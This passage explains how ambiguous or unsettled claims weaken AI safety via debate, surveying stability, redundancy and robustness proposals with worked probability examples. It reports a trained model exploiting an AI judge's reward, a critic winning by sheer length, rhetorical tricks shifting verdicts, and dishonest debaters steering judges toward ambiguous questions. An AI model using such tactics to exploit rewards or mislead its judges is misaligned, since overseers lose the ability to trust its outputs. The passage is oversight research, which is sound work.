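A developer could distinguish these cases by asking the same people again after they have forgotten their first answer. The oracle can't represent the difference, because its only input is the question, not the person who answers it. More samples help if the evidence is hard to judge and most people lean toward the right answer. If the question has two readings, more samples only measure how many people hold each, as with the panel that voted on the bridge.

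Averaging also doesn't remove errors that most of the samples share. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the reward was the average of eight independent verdicts from the AI judge, yet the model trained alone still learned to exploit it. Debate helped only after the experimenters limited how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution it attacked was correct. Averaging would likewise not remove the effect of a judge's habitual reading of "finished".

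The oracle also gives the same distribution however a debater presents the question. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people judged debates about detective stories with known culprits. When one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or a repeated first impression, verdicts moved towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The experimenters kept only manipulations that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. Still, a shift of 8.6 points would reverse a 55/45 split.

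### A tree with a few unsettled leaves

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 2% of leaf claims are unsettled, independently of each other. The chance that a tree with 100 leaves contains at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%.$$

An auditor who picks one leaf at random finds an unsettled claim only 2% of the time, but a debater who can choose the path can steer toward one.

Suppose Alice honestly defends a true conclusion that needs all 100 claims, and Bob is dishonest. The judge's usual reading goes against Alice on half of the unsettled claims, and Bob can predict which ones. So 1% of leaves are bad for Alice, and $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, of these 100-claim trees contain at least one bad leaf. Bob can defeat her in all of those trees, although checking a leaf at random would find a bad one only 1% of the time.

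Both the 2% rate and the assumption of independence are invented. Claims in one tree often share words, so unsettled claims probably cluster, leaving some trees with few or none and others with many. Alice can also avoid loose wording when she builds the tree. Even so, a low rate of unsettled claims among randomly chosen ones offers little reassurance when somebody is searching for them.

This weakness is closely tied to the reason the judge in a debate has so little to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that a judge needs very few lookups in a debate about a logic circuit, because the verdict depends on the one gate that Bob names. They also proved that choosing lookups at random can't reduce their number by more than a few, at least when the answer depends on every part of the input. Relying on one gate is harmless because a rule table determines the gate's correct output. They leave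 open what happens when some lookups are questions about human values.

### Predicting the split

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* copes with an uncertain judge by making Alice predict how people will answer. Alice carries out a plan that consults people at some steps, such as a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. A step that needs human judgment works like this:

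1. Alice states the probability that a person would answer "yes".
2. Alice and Bob jointly produce a random number that neither controls, and use it to draw an answer with that probability.
3. Alice continues the plan with the drawn answer, unless Bob objects to the probability.
4. If Bob objects, the judge collects many human answers to that one question. Alice wins if the share of "yes" is close enough to her figure, and otherwise Bob wins.

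Suppose Alice leaves out a study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if about three-quarters of them find one.

The claim "the study has a clear flaw" may be unsettled because people disagree about what counts as clear, but whether about three-quarters of raters would agree with it has a single answer. The leaf claims therefore don't have to be determinate, as long as Alice can predict how the raters will split and they come from the population she had in mind.

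The ambiguity can still cause problems for the whole argument. The guarantee covers only plans that reach the right answer more than two-thirds of the time when people's answers vary. A plan that depends on a single 60/40 claim gives the answer "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

Separate draws can also mix readings. In the dishonest argument described earlier, X is true on one reading and implies Y only on another. If 60% of people hold the first reading and 40% the second, then with independent draws both steps are accepted $0.6 \times 0.4 = 24\%$ of the time, although no single reader would accept both.

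There is a further condition, because small errors in Alice's predictions can add up over many steps. Let $M$ be the plan, and let $H'$ be an oracle whose probabilities differ slightly from those of $H$. The plan is $K$-Lipschitz if

$$\left|P(M^{H} = 1) - P(M^{H'} = 1)\right| \le K \cdot \max_z \left|P(H(z) = 1) - P(H'(z) = 1)\right|$$

for every alternative $H'$ and whatever question the plan is answering. In words, if no answer probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of the plan's conclusion changes by at most $K$ points.

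Suppose a conclusion needs 100 claims, and people are certain to accept each one. If the probability of acceptance falls to 99% for every claim, the probability that all 100 pass falls to 37%. A one-point drop for each claim has caused a 63-point drop for the conclusion, so $K$ is at least 63. If the conclusion needs only a majority of the 100, $K$ is below 2. The number of human answers needed to settle an objection grows with $K^2$, so the plan that needs all 100 claims would require roughly a thousand times as many answers as the plan that needs a majority. Even with $K = 1$, the constants in the published proof require millions of answers, so the result helps identify which plans are easier to check, but nobody could follow it as a procedure as written.

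### Stability in the safety case

Buhl and colleagues need a similar condition for their 2025 safety case. They compare debate with an ideal process that writes out every argument and counterargument and consults a judge on every path. This process is impractical to run, and training will only bring debaters close to its conclusions. They therefore assume stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the inputs don't change the overall outcome. They say they are not yet sure how to support this assumption.

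They had in mind the debate rules that *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) sets out in full. Alice splits a claim into sub-claims, and Bob gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. An argument is $\rho$-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$ whenever each sub-claim's answer changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

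For a conclusion that needs all of its $q$ sub-claims, $\rho$ equals $q$. For a majority vote in which two-thirds of the sub-claims are true, $\rho$ is only 4. If each answer has a 1% chance of changing, a conclusion that needs all of its 100 sub-claims could change in every run, because each change might fall in a separate run. The majority vote would change in at most 4% of runs.

The condition has to hold even when answers change together, which is useful here because one disputed word can affect many claims. An early version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. Three researchers found the error, corrected the definition and became co-authors.

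But the condition protects an argument only from small changes. If 40% of people read a word in the less common way, and that reading reverses every claim containing it, then $\rho\varepsilon$ for the majority vote is $4 \times 0.4 = 1.6$. A probability can't exceed 1, so the condition no longer limits anything.

When an argument is unstable, Bob can defeat it by giving low probabilities to many of its sub-claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that Alice will lose some true arguments this way, because their rules can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. The safety case treats such questions as unanswered, so instability makes debate less useful but not less safe. Leaving the question unanswered seems about right when an argument depends on whether the city "finished" its bridge.

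Stability doesn't deal with a word that changes meaning between sub-claims. Buhl and colleagues point out that if judges see only the leaves, even their ideal process might miss the change. For example, if a word has three readings, each held by a third of people, and three claims are each false on a different reading, then two-thirds of people accept each claim but nobody accepts all three. A larger panel would only make each majority clearer. Cross-examination could expose the change in meaning, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. Buhl and colleagues hope that later designs will combine the two.

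They also expect random errors to average out over training, so they worry mainly about systematic ones. Errors on an unsettled claim have features of both. If judges split 60/40 on a claim and each debate has a different judge, the rulings look random, but over many debates the average reward favours whoever argues for the more common reading.

### When redundant arguments help

A conclusion that needs only a majority of its supporting claims to be true withstands errors much better than one that needs every step in a chain, so Alice could support hers with more evidence than it needs. Li and colleagues built this into the rules. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them. Otherwise, he draws one sub-claim at random, with weights calculated from the structure of the argument, and the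 debate continues on that sub-claim.

In their example, a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the published papers support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false, and a random draw finds a false one about a quarter of the time. If she had said that only 50 do, a single false claim among the 50 could make her wrong about the majority, and Bob could win by objecting that the argument is too sensitive.

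The same arithmetic shows how many unsettled claims the argument can tolerate. If Alice has 66 supporting papers, her conclusion holds even if 16 unsettled claims are all decided against her, but if she has only 50, a single such claim is enough to overturn it.

Redundancy protects the conclusion but doesn't guarantee that the verdict will match it. Li and colleagues can prove that an honest Alice wins whatever Bob does because they model the judge as a fixed function that gives the same answer every time. If judges vary, a dishonest Bob can ignore the weights and lead the debate to an unsettled paper. Alice might then lose on that leaf, even though her conclusion didn't depend on it.

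A possible remedy is to let a trusted random process choose the sub-claim and to count how often Alice loses over many runs. Suppose two of Alice's 66 claims are unsettled and judges go against her on them half the time:

| | Chance that Alice loses a run | Expected losses in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, with 2 unsettled claims | 1.5% | 1 or 2 |
| Dishonest, with 17 false claims | 26% | 26 |

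Rejecting Alice after a single loss would be a mistake, because an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 100 runs about 78% of the time. The safety case has a similarly strict rule, under which a research paper produced by an AI agent must pass every one of several debates to be accepted. If unsettled claims made a sound paper fail 5% of its debates, it would pass 20 in a row only 36% of the time. That may be acceptable for the sake of safety, but it would discard a lot of good research.

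Counting losses works less well in deep trees. If an argument has $d$ levels, each with sensitivity $\rho$, the proof guarantees only that a dishonest Alice loses with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, this is about 1.6%. If 2% of the leaves are unsettled and half of those go against her, an honest Alice loses about 1% of the time. Distinguishing 1% from 1.6% could take thousands of runs, and with a fourth level the guarantee drops below the honest loss rate. Unsettled leaves therefore have to be rarer in deeper trees. Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules that treat the judge as a black box can do much better than $\rho^d$ questions.

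*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses redundancy to remove the need for a second debater. It calls a computation $\varepsilon$-robust if its output stays the same when at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the human answers change. The judge can then check a random sample of answers, since wrong answers can affect the output only if they exceed that fraction. If more than 5% are wrong, for example, 90 random checks have at least a 99% chance of finding one. This definition suits unsettled claims better than stability does, because it allows a few answers to change completely, while stability requires every answer to be nearly certain.

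They suggest making a task robust by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. These methods help with careless mistakes but don't settle what "finished" means. The 99 papers have a similar weakness if every paper supports the assumption only on one reading of "justified". Redundant arguments help with ambiguity when they don't share the disputed word. For example, toll records, bus timetables and photographs could show that the bridge was carrying traffic by December 2020, however anyone defines "finished".

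In some arguments, no claim can be redundant. Chen and colleagues introduce the problem with a long legal contract, where one bad passage makes the whole contract bad, so it isn't robust in their sense. A misplaced comma in a law or contract has cost governments and companies millions of dollars. They explain that someone relying on a single AI system for such a task would have to check every answer.

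### Letting one side overwrite some answers

Irving's 2025 proposal builds robustness into the debate itself:

1. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her.
2. The developer assumes that people misjudge at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions drawn from some distribution $\mu$, but doesn't know which ones.
3. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions. It may mark at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions drawn from $\mu$.
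4. Whenever the debate would put a marked question to the judge, Bob may replace the answer with any other.
5. Alice wins only if her argument survives these replacements.

If Alice's case for a false statement depends on the judge's mistakes, an honest Bob can mark those questions and supply the right answers. A dishonest Bob can also overwrite correct answers, so if Alice's argument for a true statement depends on a few of them, she has to find a more robust argument. With ideal debaters, Alice wins exactly when there is an argument that still holds whichever $\varepsilon$ fraction of the answers Bob changes.

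Bob can't write out his rule for every possible question, so the system saves a copy of him at the start, much as in cross-examination, and asks the copy about each question separately. The system also asks the copy about random questions from $\mu$ to check that it doesn't mark too many. Irving concedes that the copy may have to work out a lot in advance, and doesn't yet know how to avoid this.

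The proposal is about mistakes, but it could also cover unsettled claims. Bob would mark "The city finished the bridge in 2020" and choose whichever answer hurts Alice, so she would need an argument that works either way. Nobody would have to prove that the claim is ambiguous or decide what "finished" means. However, this would require a larger $\varepsilon$. If people misjudge 1% of questions and another 2% are unsettled, Alice's argument has to work even if Bob chooses the answers to the 3% of questions where that hurts her most.

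### Ordinary questions and chosen questions

Much depends on whether $\mu$ describes the ordinary questions that people normally get or the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. Irving warns that these could be very different, because debaters might steer towards strange questions that are rare in ordinary life and mostly fall within the misjudged fraction. If 2% of a million ordinary questions are unsettled, a debater has 20,000 to choose from.

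A developer can run the trained debaters to see which questions they choose, but may not know the distribution of ordinary questions. However, the debaters will presumably choose different questions once the rules or the judges change, so the developer would have to keep measuring. In either case, the claim that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ remains an assumption.

An ordinary distribution can also give Bob too much power. One comment on the proposal describes a debate about a single computer program, with the judge replaced by a device that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. Bob only has to overwrite the answers that bear on that one program, which are a tiny share of all possible answers. He could do the same in the bridge example, because questions about the bridge make up far less than 2% of ordinary questions. Chen and colleagues avoid this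 by counting only the questions that arise within one computation, so if there are 100 answers, Bob can overwrite only two. Irving's proposal would need a similarly narrow $\mu$, or Alice could almost never win.

The computer scientist Wei Dai raised the more basic objection that nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ by experiment without knowing the right answers. Many of the questions that debate is meant to help with have no independent source of right answers.

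Irving replied that developers can sometimes get better answers by spending more, for example on larger teams of experts with more time, and can check ordinary answers against them. They can also raise $\varepsilon$ until debate stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this second option isn't very good. It shows the largest error rate that useful arguments can tolerate, but not whether the judges' real error rate is below it.

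Wei Dai's objection has less force against the unsettled part of $\varepsilon$, because people can show that a claim is unsettled without knowing the right answer, which they would need to show that a judge is mistaken. They need two reasonable readings and the verdict on each, and careful people can often supply both. A developer could take a few hundred leaf claims from trained debates, have several people look for second readings, and count the claims whose verdict depends on the reading. More time and expertise would help them find readings they had missed, but a word like "finished" would still be ambiguous. The count would be a minimum, because some readings will occur only to a debater who needs them.
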